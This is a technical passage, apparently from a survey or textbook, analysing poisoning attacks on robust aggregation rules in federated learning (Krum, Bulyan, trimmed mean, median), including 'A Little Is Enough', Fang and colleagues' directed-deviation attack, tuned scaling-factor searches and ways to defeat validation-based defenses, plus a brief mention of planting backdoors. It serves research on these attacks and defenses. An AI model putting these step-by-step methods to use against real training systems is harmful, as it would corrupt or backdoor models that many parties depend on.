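Checking the direction of updates would not catch the attack either. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) proves that, for small enough $z$, a malicious update can be closer to the true average than an honest one and better aligned with it. Subtracting $\sigma$ counteracts the increases in parameters that honest clients raise, but it pushes the parameters they lower further down. If these two effects roughly cancel, the inner product with the honest mean stays positive, and the condition that Xie and colleagues attacked still holds. The harm comes from a large step roughly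 perpendicular to the honest mean, which has the same sign in every round.

With 12 malicious clients out of 51, Bulyan's first stage, which runs Krum repeatedly, keeps 27 updates. If all 12 malicious updates are among them, their share rises from 24 to 44 percent. In the second stage, the attacker then needs only 2 of the 15 honest values to lie beyond its own, which allows a $z$ of 1.45 by the first formula or 1.11 by the second. For each parameter, the server averages the $27 - 24 = 3$ values nearest the median, and all three can be malicious.

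### What the experiments measured

Baruch and colleagues split the training data among 51 clients, the smallest number for which Bulyan allows 12 malicious ones. For MNIST they used a network with one hidden layer and about 80,000 parameters, which reached 96.1 percent accuracy without an attack. For CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, they used a convolutional network with about a million parameters, which reached 59.6 percent. They took the best test accuracy from any round, which favors the defender.

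They first measured how much damage a given shift does when no rule dilutes it. All 51 clients moved all their parameters by $z$ standard deviations, and the server averaged the results, so the average moved by exactly $z\sigma$. The best accuracies, in percent, were:

| Dataset | $z = 0$ | $z = 0.5$ | $z = 1$ | $z = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.1 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.6 | 28.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

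A shift of half a standard deviation cuts the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by more than half, while the MNIST model tolerates a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the tasks. On MNIST, the clients' updates soon point in similar directions, which leaves little variance to hide an attack in. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the honest updates' spread to the length of their mean, a shift of $z$ standard deviations is about $z\rho$ times as long as that mean. The same $z$ therefore produces a larger displacement relative to the mean when the clients' updates differ more.

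They then compared the rules on MNIST, with 12 malicious clients and $z = 1.5$. Krum did worst, followed by Bulyan and the trimmed mean, while the plain average lost only a little accuracy. Their trimmed mean averages the $n - 2m$ values nearest the median, a slight change from Yin and colleagues' version, which drops $m$ values from each end.

The order was the same on CIFAR-10, where 10 of the 51 clients (about 20 percent) were malicious and $z$ was 1. The paper reports drops in accuracy as percentages of the clean accuracy, so a 66 percent drop means that accuracy fell from 59.6 percent to about 20 percent, an impact of 39 points.

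| Rule | Values averaged per parameter | Malicious among them, at most | Relative drop | Remaining accuracy | Attack impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 51 | 10 | 28% | 43% | 17 points |
| Trimmed mean | 31 | 10 | 45% | 33% | 27 points |
| Bulyan | 11 | 10 | 52% | 29% | 31 points |
| Krum | 1 | 1 | 66% | 20% | 39 points |

The second and third columns largely explain the order. The plain average keeps all 41 honest updates, which dilute the shift to about $0.2\,\sigma$. The robust rules discard values that look extreme, but here most of these are honest, including those on the far side of the mean that would have balanced the malicious shift. The abstract of the conference version of *A Little Is Enough* describes this as turning the defenses' power against them. Under Krum, nothing dilutes the shift. Its 20 percent accuracy almost exactly matches the first experiment's result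 when every client moved by one standard deviation, which suggests that Krum returned the malicious update in nearly every round.

Krum also fails with very few malicious clients. When 5 percent of the clients were malicious (two or three out of 51), its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by a third, to about 40 percent.

A server cannot respond by going back to plain averaging, because a single enormous update would then ruin the model. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker who is unsure which rule the server uses can have one client send such an update and the others send the small shift. The enormous update ruins the model if the server averages, and if the server uses a robust rule, the attacker has wasted only one client.

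The experiments support the claim that small shifts are dangerous better than they support the formula. For 12 malicious clients out of 51, the derivation gives a $z$ of 0.60, or 0.36 with the corrected denominator, but the MNIST experiment used 1.5. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 1, about twice what the first formula gives for 10 malicious clients. Baruch and colleagues chose 1.5 to leave a margin below the 1.75 of their example, but that example has twice as many malicious clients. A $z$ of 1.5 is roughly right for Bulyan's second stage. Against the trimmed mean, the malicious values still did harm even though they were too far out to be the median in most parameters.

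The paper also adapts the method to plant a backdoor. The attacker trains a backdoored model while keeping every parameter within $z$ standard deviations of the mean.

### How well the assumptions hold

Baruch and colleagues infer from IID data that each parameter's values are normally distributed. This does not follow, because clients can draw from the same distribution and still produce very skewed values. Suppose a parameter matters only for a rare kind of example, so that 25 of 26 honest clients send 0 and one sends 1. The mean is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.19. With $z = 1.43$, the 24 malicious clients send −0.24. No honest value lies below that, and the median is 0, as it would be without the attack. The derivation fails for such parameters, but the attack only needs to succeed on enough of the others.

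The simple noise model used to derive the limits for Krum is also inexact. It puts the limit at 1.36 for 12 malicious clients, yet Krum failed on MNIST at 1.5. *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) reports a similar result on MNIST with 30 percent malicious clients and $z = 1.5$, where both Krum and the trimmed mean lost much of their accuracy after the early rounds.

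Partial knowledge should weaken the attack only slightly when data are IID. The mean of 12 clients' updates misses the true mean by about $0.29\,\sigma$ in each parameter. That is large compared with a $z$ of 0.36, but the errors point in random directions and add only one twelfth of $d\sigma^2$ to the squared distance that Krum measures. With non-IID data, the estimates can be biased, and adding more clients of the same kind would not correct the bias. A NeurIPS reviewer asked what share of clients counts as representative and noted that the evaluation did not state whether the 12 malicious clients had seen the honest updates. If they had, the experiments would not support the claim about partial knowledge.

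Another reviewer questioned whether the paper had found a flaw in the defenses or had merely tested them outside the conditions under which they work. Krum's guarantee, for example, requires the noise to be small compared with the gradient. The summary review at NeurIPS also noted that some of the attacked methods may still be robust in their original setting. This is a fair point about the theorems, but it does not help someone who wants to train a model. The conference version's abstract reports that the variance is already high enough for the attack on MNIST, about the easiest task in common use, and that corrupting fewer than 25 percent of clients can halve accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar image set with 100 classes. For MNIST, that is a much larger loss than in the first version, where accuracy was still 77.8 percent even when every client shifted its update by $1.5\,\sigma$.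 Defenses such as momentum address this problem by reducing the variance of honest updates.

One reviewer also called the experiments oversimplified, with too few models and only small datasets. The same reviewer objected to the claim that all existing defenses assume small changes are harmless. DRACO, a 2018 method, makes no assumption about what malicious machines send. It has several machines compute the same gradients so that the server can compare the answers. Its omission matters less for federated learning, where clients don't share their data and so cannot repeat one another's work.

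Later researchers often used the attack without its original formula for $z$. *FedSECA* (2024) found that computing $z$ from the number of clients made the attack ineffective in a cross-silo system, which has a few institutions instead of many devices, and set $z$ slightly above 1 by trial. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (2022) searched a grid of values for the most damaging one. Searching makes the attack stronger in experiments, but a real attacker would need a way to test different values. The attack remains a standard test, although later comparisons found stronger ones. It still degraded Krum and Multi-Krum in particular in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026), which concerns models that attach error ranges to their predictions.

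The attack did poorly in a very different setting. Wang (2024), in *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank*, trained search engines on simulated clicks from 10 clients, of which 1 to 4 were malicious and saw only their own updates. Under plain averaging, the small shift did less damage than clicking on irrelevant results in all but one of the conditions tested, so Wang did not try it against robust rules. Averaging dilutes the attack more than any other rule, so this result says little about how the attack would have done against Krum. When only one client is malicious, it has a single update to learn from, so the standard deviation is zero and the client sends its honest update unchanged.

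## Pushing each parameter against its direction of change

Baruch and colleagues shift every parameter the same way in every round, whether training is raising or lowering it. The attack by Fang and colleagues (USENIX Security 2020) picks a direction for each parameter separately, trying to push it opposite to the way honest training would move it in the current round. Fang and colleagues tailor the attack to the server's aggregation rule.

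### The objective

Let $s$ be a vector of $d$ signs, where $s_j = 1$ if parameter $j$ would rise in this round without an attack and $s_j = -1$ if it would fall. Let $w$ be the global model that the server would compute without the attack and $w'$ the one it computes under attack. In every round, the attacker looks for the solution of

$$\max_{w'_1, \dots, w'_m} \; s^{\top}(w - w'), \qquad w = \mathcal{A}(w_1, \dots, w_n), \quad w' = \mathcal{A}(w'_1, \dots, w'_m, w_{m+1}, \dots, w_n).$$

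Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation rule, $w_i$ is the model that client $i$ would honestly send, and the first $m$ clients are malicious. The product $s^{\top}(w - w')$ adds up how far the attack moves each parameter against its direction of change, counting movement in that direction as negative. Fang and colleagues call this sum the directed deviation.

They had first tried to maximize the total displacement $\lVert w - w' \rVert_1$, regardless of direction. With a logistic regression classifier on MNIST, the two goals gave these error rates, in percent:

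| Goal | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Largest displacement | 87 | 10 | 12 |
| Largest directed deviation | 80 | 52 | 29 |

The undirected attack did no harm under the trimmed mean or the median. It moves each parameter in whichever direction the aggregation rule allows a larger change, which is often the direction training would have moved it anyway. Under Krum, the attacker can move the model so far that the direction hardly matters.

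### Attacking Krum

Krum returns one client's update unchanged, so the attacker needs Krum to select a malicious one. Fang and colleagues make two simplifications because searching over all possible malicious updates is too hard.

They restrict the malicious model to the one the server sent out at the start of the round, moved by the same amount $\lambda$ against the direction of change in every parameter. As an update, this is

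$$-\lambda s, \qquad \lambda > 0 .$$

The attacker also has the other $m - 1$ malicious clients send copies of the malicious update to support it. Krum scores an update by its distances to its $n - m - 2$ nearest neighbors. Since $m - 1$ of these are now at distance zero, only $n - 2m - 1$ honest updates contribute to the score. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, that is 59 honest updates. The attacker then only has to find the largest $\lambda$ at which Krum still selects the malicious update.

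In the form $\mu + \gamma p$, the perturbation direction is $p = -s$. If every entry of the honest mean has the same size $a$, the scaling factor is $\gamma = a + \lambda$, because the perturbation has to cancel the honest step before it can move the update backward. Fang and colleagues also tried starting from the update that Krum would have selected without the attack, but found this less effective, probably because that update has its own random noise, which already sets it some distance from the others and leaves less room for the deliberate shift.

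To start the search, the attacker needs a value that is certainly large enough. Fang and colleagues prove that any solution satisfies

$$\lambda \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{(n-2m-1)\,d}\; \min_{i\ \text{honest}} \sum_{l \in N_i} \lVert u_l - u_i \rVert^2} \;+\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \max_{i\ \text{honest}} \lVert u_i \rVert ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - m - 2$ honest updates nearest to $u_i$. If Krum selects the malicious update, its score is no higher than the lowest honest score, which the sum under the root bounds. The malicious update has length $\sqrt{d}\,\lambda$, so by the triangle inequality it lies at least $\sqrt{d}\,\lambda - \lVert u_l \rVert$ from an honest update $u_l$. If $\lambda$ were above the bound, these distances would make the malicious score too high.

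The attacker sets $\lambda$ to this bound and runs Krum locally to check whether it selects the malicious update. If not, the attacker halves $\lambda$ and tries again, stopping if $\lambda$ falls below $10^{-5}$. Once it finds a value that works, it replaces the exact copies of the malicious update with random vectors within a distance of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ from it, because a server could easily spot identical submissions. The attack does more damage when $\varepsilon$ is smaller.

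Shejwalkar and Houmansadr point out that the search stops at the first value that works and never tries to increase it. The result can therefore be little more than half the best value. In the toy round where the honest updates are spread five times as widely around the same mean, the bound is 2.64. Krum rejects the malicious update at 2.64, 1.32 and 0.66 and selects it at 0.33, so the attacker sends (−0.33, −0.33). Krum would have selected anything up to almost (−0.5, −0.5).

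The original toy round has no solution. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the malicious update approaches (0, 0), and its score is the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest honest updates, $0.89 + 1.16 = 2.05$. The honest update (1.0, 0.4) has a score of 0.18. Increasing $\lambda$ moves the malicious update farther from the honest updates. The search for a solution starts at $\lambda = 1.16$ and stops without finding one after 17 halvings.

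### How much the honest updates must disagree

The toy attack fails because the honest updates are too close together. If their spread grows while their mean stays fixed, Krum first selects a malicious update near (0, 0) when the spread reaches 3.75 times its original value. The ratio $\rho$ of the honest updates' spread to the length of their mean is then about 0.82, compared with 0.22 in the original round.

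The usual noise model, with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each parameter, gives a similar threshold for larger systems. An update near zero beats a typical honest one if

$$\lVert \mu \rVert^2 < \left( \frac{2(n-m-2)}{n-2m-1} - 1 \right) d\sigma^2 .$$

With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the bracket is 1.64, so $\rho$ must exceed 0.78. If every entry of $\mu$ has size $a$, the attacker can choose $\lambda$ up to about $1.28\,\sigma - a$.

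A one-dimensional example from Xie and colleagues, with $\rho = 0.84$, lies just above these thresholds. Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious ones send −0.1. The malicious score is 0.0244 and the lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1 although the honest mean is 0.22. Krum would accept a malicious value as low as about −0.22, the negative of the honest mean.

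With 20 malicious clients out of 100, Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum holds only if $\rho$ is below about 0.028. Between 0.028 and 0.78, the guarantee does not apply, but the directed deviation attack finds no solution either. Where real training falls depends largely on the batch size. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) measured the ratio over the first 100 training steps for several batch sizes, to check when the conditions for rules such as Multi-Krum hold. In Fang and colleagues' main experiments, each client usually took one step on a batch of 32 examples, and the clients' data were non-IID, which widens the spread further.

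### Attacking Krum with partial knowledge

A partial-knowledge attacker knows neither $s$ nor Krum's scores. It estimates $s$ from the signs of the mean of its $m$ honest updates. Then it simulates Krum on one malicious update and those $m$ honest updates, which stand in for the honest clients' updates, and searches by halving as before for a $\lambda$ that makes Krum select the malicious update. If no value works, it adds a second copy of the malicious update to the simulation, then a third, until Krum selects one of them.

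Adding copies made the attack more effective in practice. But the simulation only roughly approximates the server's calculation, because the proportion of malicious updates in the simulation depends on how many copies the attacker had to add.

### Attacking the trimmed mean and the median

The trimmed mean and the median aggregate each parameter separately, so the attacker can target them one at a time. If training would raise a parameter, all malicious clients send values below the smallest value from any honest client, and if training would lower it, they send values above the largest.

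Fang and colleagues show that this is the exact optimum of their objective for the trimmed mean. Once all $m$ malicious values are below the honest ones, the server trims them all, so lowering them further changes nothing. As in the crude attack, the damage comes from the honest values that the server trims at the other end.

In the toy round, both parameters rise and their smallest honest values are 0.8 and 0.2, so the two malicious clients can send values such as (0.6, 0.15). The server trims two values at each end, which removes every malicious value, but the trimmed mean still falls to about (0.90, 0.37), the same as with (−100, −100).

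When 20 of 100 clients are malicious, the same calculation gives a different shift for each rule. If the honest values are normally distributed, the trimmed mean averages the lowest 60 of the 80 honest values, whose average is $0.42\,\sigma$ below the honest mean. The median is halfway between the 30th and 31st lowest honest values, about $0.32\,\sigma$ below the honest mean. Under Krum, the attacker can shift each parameter by up to $1.28\,\sigma$. Any parameter whose honest change is smaller than the shift moves in the wrong direction.

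Since the trimmed mean doesn't depend on how far out the malicious values are, the attacker can keep them close to the honest ones to avoid suspicion. Fang and colleagues draw them at random from an interval between the honest extreme and either twice or half its value. Because they use the parameters themselves, not the round's changes, this interval can be much wider than the honest spread. If a rising parameter is near 0.5 and the honest clients agree on it to within 0.001, the malicious values lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.5. The interval's width doesn't affect the trimmed mean or the median, but a server that looked for outliers would find the malicious values easily.

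With partial knowledge, the attacker has to guess where the honest values end. It estimates each parameter's mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ from its own clients and draws the malicious values from

$$[\mu_j - 4\sigma_j,\; \mu_j - 3\sigma_j] \quad \text{if } s_j = 1, \qquad [\mu_j + 3\sigma_j,\; \mu_j + 4\sigma_j] \quad \text{if } s_j = -1 .$$

The attacker here wants its values to lie beyond all 80 honest values. A value three standard deviations from the mean does so with probability $\Phi(3)^{80} \approx 0.90$, and at four standard deviations the probability is above 0.99. Baruch and colleagues instead choose a shift below two standard deviations, so that some honest values lie farther out than theirs.

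Estimating the signs is harder than estimating the range. For a neural network trained on MNIST with the trimmed mean, the partial-knowledge attacker got 76 percent of the signs right with 100 clients and 72 percent with 50, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At 76 percent, the wrong pushes cancel about a third of the right ones, which leaves roughly half the directed deviation the attack would have if every sign were right. Its impact on that network also fell by about half, from 17 points to 8.

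### Results with 20 malicious clients out of 100

Fang and colleagues used four datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), CH-MNIST (tissue images) and Breast Cancer Wisconsin (569 examples in two classes), and averaged each result over 50 runs. To make the data non-IID, they divided the clients into as many groups as there are classes and sent each example to its class's group with probability 0.5. They set $\beta = m$ for the trimmed mean.

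In a comparison attack, malicious clients drew each parameter at random from a normal distribution fitted to the honest clients' values. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Data and model | Rule | No attack | Random values | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | Krum | 14 | 13 | 72 | 80 |
| | Trimmed mean | 12 | 11 | 23 | 52 |
| | Median | 13 | 13 | 19 | 29 |
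| MNIST, neural network | Krum | 11 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| | Trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| | Median | 6 | 6 | 28 | 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | Krum | 16 | 16 | 90 | 91 |
| | Trimmed mean | 10 | 10 | 26 | 28 |
| | Median | 9 | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| CH-MNIST, neural network | Krum | 29 | 30 | 73 | 81 |
| | Trimmed mean | 17 | 25 | 69 | 69 |
| | Median | 17 | 20 | 57 | 63 |
| Breast Cancer, neural network | Krum | 3 | 4 | 17 | 17 |
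| | Trimmed mean | 2 | 3 | 14 | 15 |
| | Median | 3 | 3 | 17 | 18 |

Random values rarely did any harm because they act like updates from a few more noisy honest clients. Krum did worst on every dataset except Breast Cancer, as expected from the calculated shifts. Its error on Fashion-MNIST was 90 percent, the same as random guessing among ten classes. The median should also be slightly safer than the trimmed mean according to the calculated shifts, but this was not consistently true in the experiments. On MNIST, the median did better with logistic regression and worse with the neural network.

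Even for logistic regression, to which the trimmed mean's error bounds apply, an attacker with full knowledge raised the error under the trimmed mean from 12 to 52 percent. An attacker with partial knowledge raised it only to 23 percent, and this gap between the two attackers is the largest in the table.

Fang and colleagues also let the server keep the model with the lowest test error instead of the last one. For the neural network on MNIST, this hardly helped Krum, whose error under the partial-knowledge attack was still 69 percent, but it reduced the attack's impact on the median from 22 percentage points to 5. Returning to an earlier model when the training error suddenly rises would not help against this attack, because the training error keeps falling until the model converges.

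Trimming more values made the attack on the trimmed mean somewhat weaker, but slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack. Fang and colleagues attribute the weaker attack to the server discarding more malicious values. This can explain only part of the effect, because at $\beta = 20$ the server already discards nearly all of them. The rest probably comes from the trimmed mean turning into the median as $\beta$ approaches 49, which reduces the largest possible shift from 0.42 to 0.32 standard deviations.

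### Attacks aimed at the wrong rule

An attacker who does not know the server's rule can guess one and compute the attack for it. Fang and colleagues tested this with partial knowledge on MNIST, again with logistic regression. The error rates, in percent, were:

| Attack computed for | Server uses Krum | Server uses trimmed mean | Server uses median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 14 | 12 | 13 |
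| Krum | 70 | 15 | 18 |
| Trimmed mean | 14 | 25 | 20 |

The attack on the trimmed mean has no effect on Krum, because it sets every parameter three to four standard deviations from the mean and Krum accepts at most 1.28. Fang and colleagues say that the Krum attack transfers well to the trimmed mean and the median, citing relative increases in error of 25 and 38 percent. The absolute increases are 3 and 5 percentage points, so an attacker who wrongly assumes that the server uses Krum loses most of the attack's effect. The trimmed mean attack does work against the median, as expected, since Fang and colleagues use the same attack for both.

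The Krum attack also works against Bulyan, whose first stage runs Krum repeatedly. It raised the error from 14 percent to 36 percent with partial knowledge and 38 percent with full knowledge. Bulyan's second stage therefore prevents much, but far from all, of the damage the attack does to Krum.

### Later measurements

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that Fang and colleagues' attack had much smaller effects on IID data, and that attacks tailored with their own framework did more damage under every rule. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) retested Fang and colleagues' attack, also on IID data with 20 percent malicious clients. In both comparisons, the attacker knew the aggregation rule and saw only its own clients' honest updates. The table gives attack impacts in points.

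| Data | Rule | Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | Mouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Multi-Krum | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| | Trimmed mean | 1.7 | 21.3 |
| | Median | 1.5 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Multi-Krum | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| | Trimmed mean | 12.9 | 52.4 |
| | Median | 12.6 | 34.6 |

The two sets of results agree closely for Multi-Krum but not for the other rules. Part of the difference probably comes from how accuracy is measured. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr evaluate the best model from any round, while Mouri and colleagues average the accuracy over the last tenth of training. Fang and colleagues' own test with the best model showed that this choice can matter a lot for the median. The MNIST networks also differ, and the implementations of the attack may too. The low figures are therefore weak evidence that the attack needs non-IID data, even though Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe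 it as performing poorly on IID data.

### Checking updates against validation data

Fang and colleagues also proposed two defenses, adapted from methods for removing poisoned training examples. Both require the server to have a small labeled validation set. For each client, the server runs its aggregation rule with and without that client's update and tests both models on the validation set. Error Rate based Rejection (ERR) removes the $m$ updates whose inclusion raises the error rate most. Loss Function based Rejection (LFR) does the same with the loss, which also reflects how confident the model is in its answers. A third defense, Union, removes every update that either method would remove. The server then aggregates the remaining updates with its robust rule.

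The tests used 100 validation examples, logistic regression on MNIST and attackers with partial knowledge. The error rates, in percent, were:

| Server's rule | Defense | No attack | Krum attack | Trimmed mean attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | none | 14 | 72 | 13 |
| | ERR | 14 | 62 | 13 |
| | LFR | 14 | 58 | 14 |
| | Union | 14 | 48 | 14 |
| Trimmed mean | none | 12 | 15 | 23 |
| | ERR | 12 | 17 | 21 |
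| | LFR | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| | Union | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Median | none | 13 | 17 | 19 |
| | ERR | 13 | 21 | 25 |
| | LFR | 13 | 20 | 13 |
| | Union | 13 | 19 | 14 |

LFR completely stops the trimmed mean attack when the aggregation rule is the trimmed mean or the median. ERR does much worse, probably because one update among 100 seldom changes the model's prediction on any of 100 examples, so many clients get the same score. LFR uses the loss, which also reflects changes too small to alter a prediction.

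Neither method is good enough against the Krum attack, probably because of the supporting copies. If the server leaves out the malicious update that Krum selected, Krum can select a nearly identical one, and the validation loss barely changes. In several cases the defenses increased the error because they removed honest updates. Fang and colleagues add that a server using these defenses would be slower to learn from new kinds of data, since updates based on such data can look harmful.

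Another objection is that the defense needs validation data. Mouri and colleagues criticize FLTrust, a different defense that also relies on a trusted dataset at the server, because federated learning is supposed to keep client data off the server. This objection doesn't apply if the server's operator can collect a hundred examples without using the clients' data.

### Defeating the combined defense with enormous updates

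Shejwalkar and Houmansadr argue that an attacker can defeat all of these defenses by adding an arbitrarily large vector to the honest mean. In the case they explain, the server computes the scores with Multi-Krum, which discards the enormous updates whether or not the server leaves one of them out. Every comparison is therefore between two averages of honest updates, so all clients receive nearly equal scores and the server cannot tell which to remove.

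In the toy round, suppose both malicious clients send (−100, −100) and Multi-Krum averages all but two of the updates. With all seven updates, the result is the honest mean, (1.0, 0.5). If the server leaves out one malicious update, Multi-Krum discards the other one and the honest update (0.9, 0.8), which gives (1.025, 0.425). Leaving out (0.9, 0.8) gives the same result. The two malicious updates and this honest one therefore have identical scores, so the server, which removes only two updates, can remove both malicious ones only by luck.

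Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested the attack against Union with the trimmed mean. Accuracy fell to about that of random guessing on every dataset. On MNIST, the attack's impact was 84.2 points, whether or not the attacker saw the honest updates. Fang and colleagues' own attack had an impact of at most 0.3 points against the same defense. ERR, LFR and Union are still used as test cases, for example in *Beyond Denial-of-Service* (2026).

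The argument about equal scores is less convincing for the trimmed mean than for Multi-Krum. In the toy round, leaving out a malicious update moves the trimmed mean from (0.90, 0.37) to (0.95, 0.45), and leaving out an honest update never has this effect on both parameters. LFR detected this kind of difference in Fang and colleagues' experiments. But if the server averages the updates that pass the check, one enormous update that passes in a single round is enough to ruin the model.

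The collapse therefore happens only if the server takes a plain average at the end, but Fang and colleagues describe a server that applies a robust rule to the remaining updates. Such a rule would discard the enormous values, so the attack could shift the result only as far as the rule allows. The check can still raise that limit by removing honest updates. If it removes 20 of them and no malicious ones, the malicious share rises from 20 to 25 percent, and the largest shift under the trimmed mean grows from 0.42 to about 0.55 standard deviations.

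## Tuning an attack to a known aggregation rule

Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum always pushes each model parameter against the sign of its change in that round, and stops at the first step size that works. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr drop both restrictions. Their attacker tries several perturbation directions beforehand and keeps the one that does the most damage on the task. In every round, it then searches for the best scaling factor along that direction.

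### The objective

All malicious clients send the same update, $\mu + \gamma p$. With the malicious clients numbered first, the attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{\gamma,\, p} \; \bigl\lVert \mu - \mathcal{A}(\underbrace{\mu + \gamma p, \dots, \mu + \gamma p}_{m \text{ copies}},\, u_{m+1}, \dots, u_n) \bigr\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the server's aggregation rule. Robust rules sort or select updates, so they are generally not differentiable, and the attacker cannot simply follow a gradient to the best $\gamma$ and $p$. Fixing $p$ in advance leaves a search over one number.

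With partial knowledge, the attacker uses the same formulas but computes $\mu$ from its own clients' honest updates alone.

The objective measures distance and ignores direction, like the undirected goal that Fang and colleagues found harmless under the trimmed mean and the median. Fixing $p$ changes the outcome because it lets the attacker move the malicious update only along one line.

### Three directions

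Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use three perturbation directions.

- Inverse unit vector, $p = -\mu / \lVert \mu \rVert$. The malicious update is the honest mean, shortened or reversed.
- Inverse standard deviation, $p = -\sigma$. Each parameter moves in proportion to how much the honest clients disagree about it.
- Inverse sign, $p = -\operatorname{sign}(\mu)$. Each parameter moves by the same amount against the honest mean.

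Earlier attacks had used versions of all three perturbation directions. With the inverse unit vector, the malicious update equals $-\epsilon\mu$ for $\epsilon = \gamma/\lVert\mu\rVert - 1$, which is the inner product manipulation attack of Xie, Koyejo and Gupta. The inverse standard deviation gives Baruch and colleagues' attack, with $\gamma$ found by search instead of their $z$. The inverse sign resembles Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum, but their attack starts from the unchanged global model instead of the honest mean.

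In the toy round, where $\mu$ is (1.0, 0.5), Krum accepts the malicious update up to the following limits.

| Direction | Largest $\gamma$ | Krum returns | Distance from $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse unit vector | 0.30 | (0.73, 0.37) | 0.30 |
| Inverse standard deviation | 1.52 | (0.79, 0.20) | 0.37 |
| Inverse sign | 0.27 | (0.73, 0.23) | 0.38 |

The three results can be compared by distance but not by $\gamma$, because the three vectors $p$ have different lengths. All the distances are larger than the 0.14 that Baruch and colleagues' first formula achieves in the same round. Fang and colleagues' attack finds no solution in that round.

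With the inverse unit vector, $\gamma$ can only reach about 0.30 because sending identical malicious updates also lowers the score of a nearby honest update. Both malicious updates are among the three nearest neighbors of the honest update (0.8, 0.5). Just above $\gamma = 0.298$, its score drops below the malicious score and Krum selects the honest update.

Chance differences in position like these matter less in a large model. With independent noise and 20 malicious clients out of 100, Krum accepts a displacement of up to about $1.28\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$ in any direction. The limit on $\gamma$ is then $1.28\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$ for the inverse unit vector, 1.28 for the inverse standard deviation and $1.28\,\sigma$ for the inverse sign. The displacement can therefore be equally large in all three cases, so any difference in damage comes from its direction.

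### An objective for each rule

For Krum, the attacker looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which Krum still returns the malicious update. If every honest update lies five times as far from the mean as in the toy round, Fang and colleagues' attack sends (−0.33, −0.33), while the tuned attack with the inverse sign sends about (−0.35, −0.85). The tuned update is 1.91 from the honest mean, compared with 1.57 for Fang and colleagues' update and 1.80 for the best one their search could have found. About two thirds of the gain comes from the finer search and the rest from starting at the honest mean.

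Multi-Krum averages several selected updates, so the attacker looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which all $m$ malicious updates are selected. This keeps the number of honest updates in the average as small as possible. With 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, the condition $n - k > 2m + 2$ limits Multi-Krum to averaging at most 27 updates. If it averages 27, including all 10 malicious ones, the malicious share rises from 20 to 37 percent. Requiring all $m$ to be selected is a simplification, because a larger $\gamma$ could sometimes move the average farther even with fewer malicious updates selected.

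Bulyan chooses its first group of updates the same way, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attack it with the same objective. They expect its second stage to have little effect, because the malicious values are distributed much like honest ones.

Adaptive federated averaging (AFA), a 2019 rule by Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, weights each client by its record in earlier rounds. The server computes a weighted average of the updates and uses cosine similarity to measure how closely each update's direction agrees with that average. It discards updates whose similarity falls outside a range set by the mean, median and standard deviation of all the similarities. A client's weight falls when the server discards its update and otherwise rises or stays the same. The attacker again tries to get all its updates selected. It does not know the weights, so it assumes they are equal. The attack might do more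 damage with the true weights.

For the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker applies the general objective directly and looks for the $\gamma$ that puts the server's result farthest from $\mu$.

### The search for the scaling factor

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use the same search procedure for every aggregation rule. The procedure requires a yes-or-no test, such as whether Krum selects the malicious update.

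1. The attacker starts with a large value, $\gamma_0$, and runs the test.
2. If the test fails, it lowers $\gamma$. If the test succeeds, it records $\gamma$ and then raises it.
3. It halves the size of the change and repeats, until $\gamma$ is within a small tolerance of the last recorded success.

Because it raises $\gamma$ again after a success, the search closes in on the limit from both sides.

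As printed, however, the procedure has an error. It sets the first step to $\gamma_0/2$ but changes $\gamma$ by only half a step each time, so the changes are $\gamma_0/4$, $\gamma_0/8$, $\gamma_0/16$ and so on, which add up to $\gamma_0/2$. The search therefore cannot reach the limit on $\gamma$ if $\gamma_0$ is more than twice that limit.

For the inverse unit vector in the toy round, the limit is 0.298. From $\gamma_0 = 1$, the search tries 1, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and further values that approach 0.5. Krum rejects every one, so the attacker never records a success and the search never meets its stopping condition. From $\gamma_0 = 0.5$, the search tries 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.281, which is the first value Krum accepts, and then settles at 0.298.

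Doubling the first step fixes this, because the steps then add up to $\gamma_0$ and the search can reach any value between 0 and $2\gamma_0$. The attacks succeeded in the experiments, so either the starting values must usually have been low enough or the code must have differed from the printed version. Implementing the printed version with the inverse unit vector or the inverse sign requires adjusting the starting value during training, because the limits for these two shrink with the spread of the honest updates. The limit for the inverse standard deviation stays near 1.28 because $p$ shrinks with the spread.

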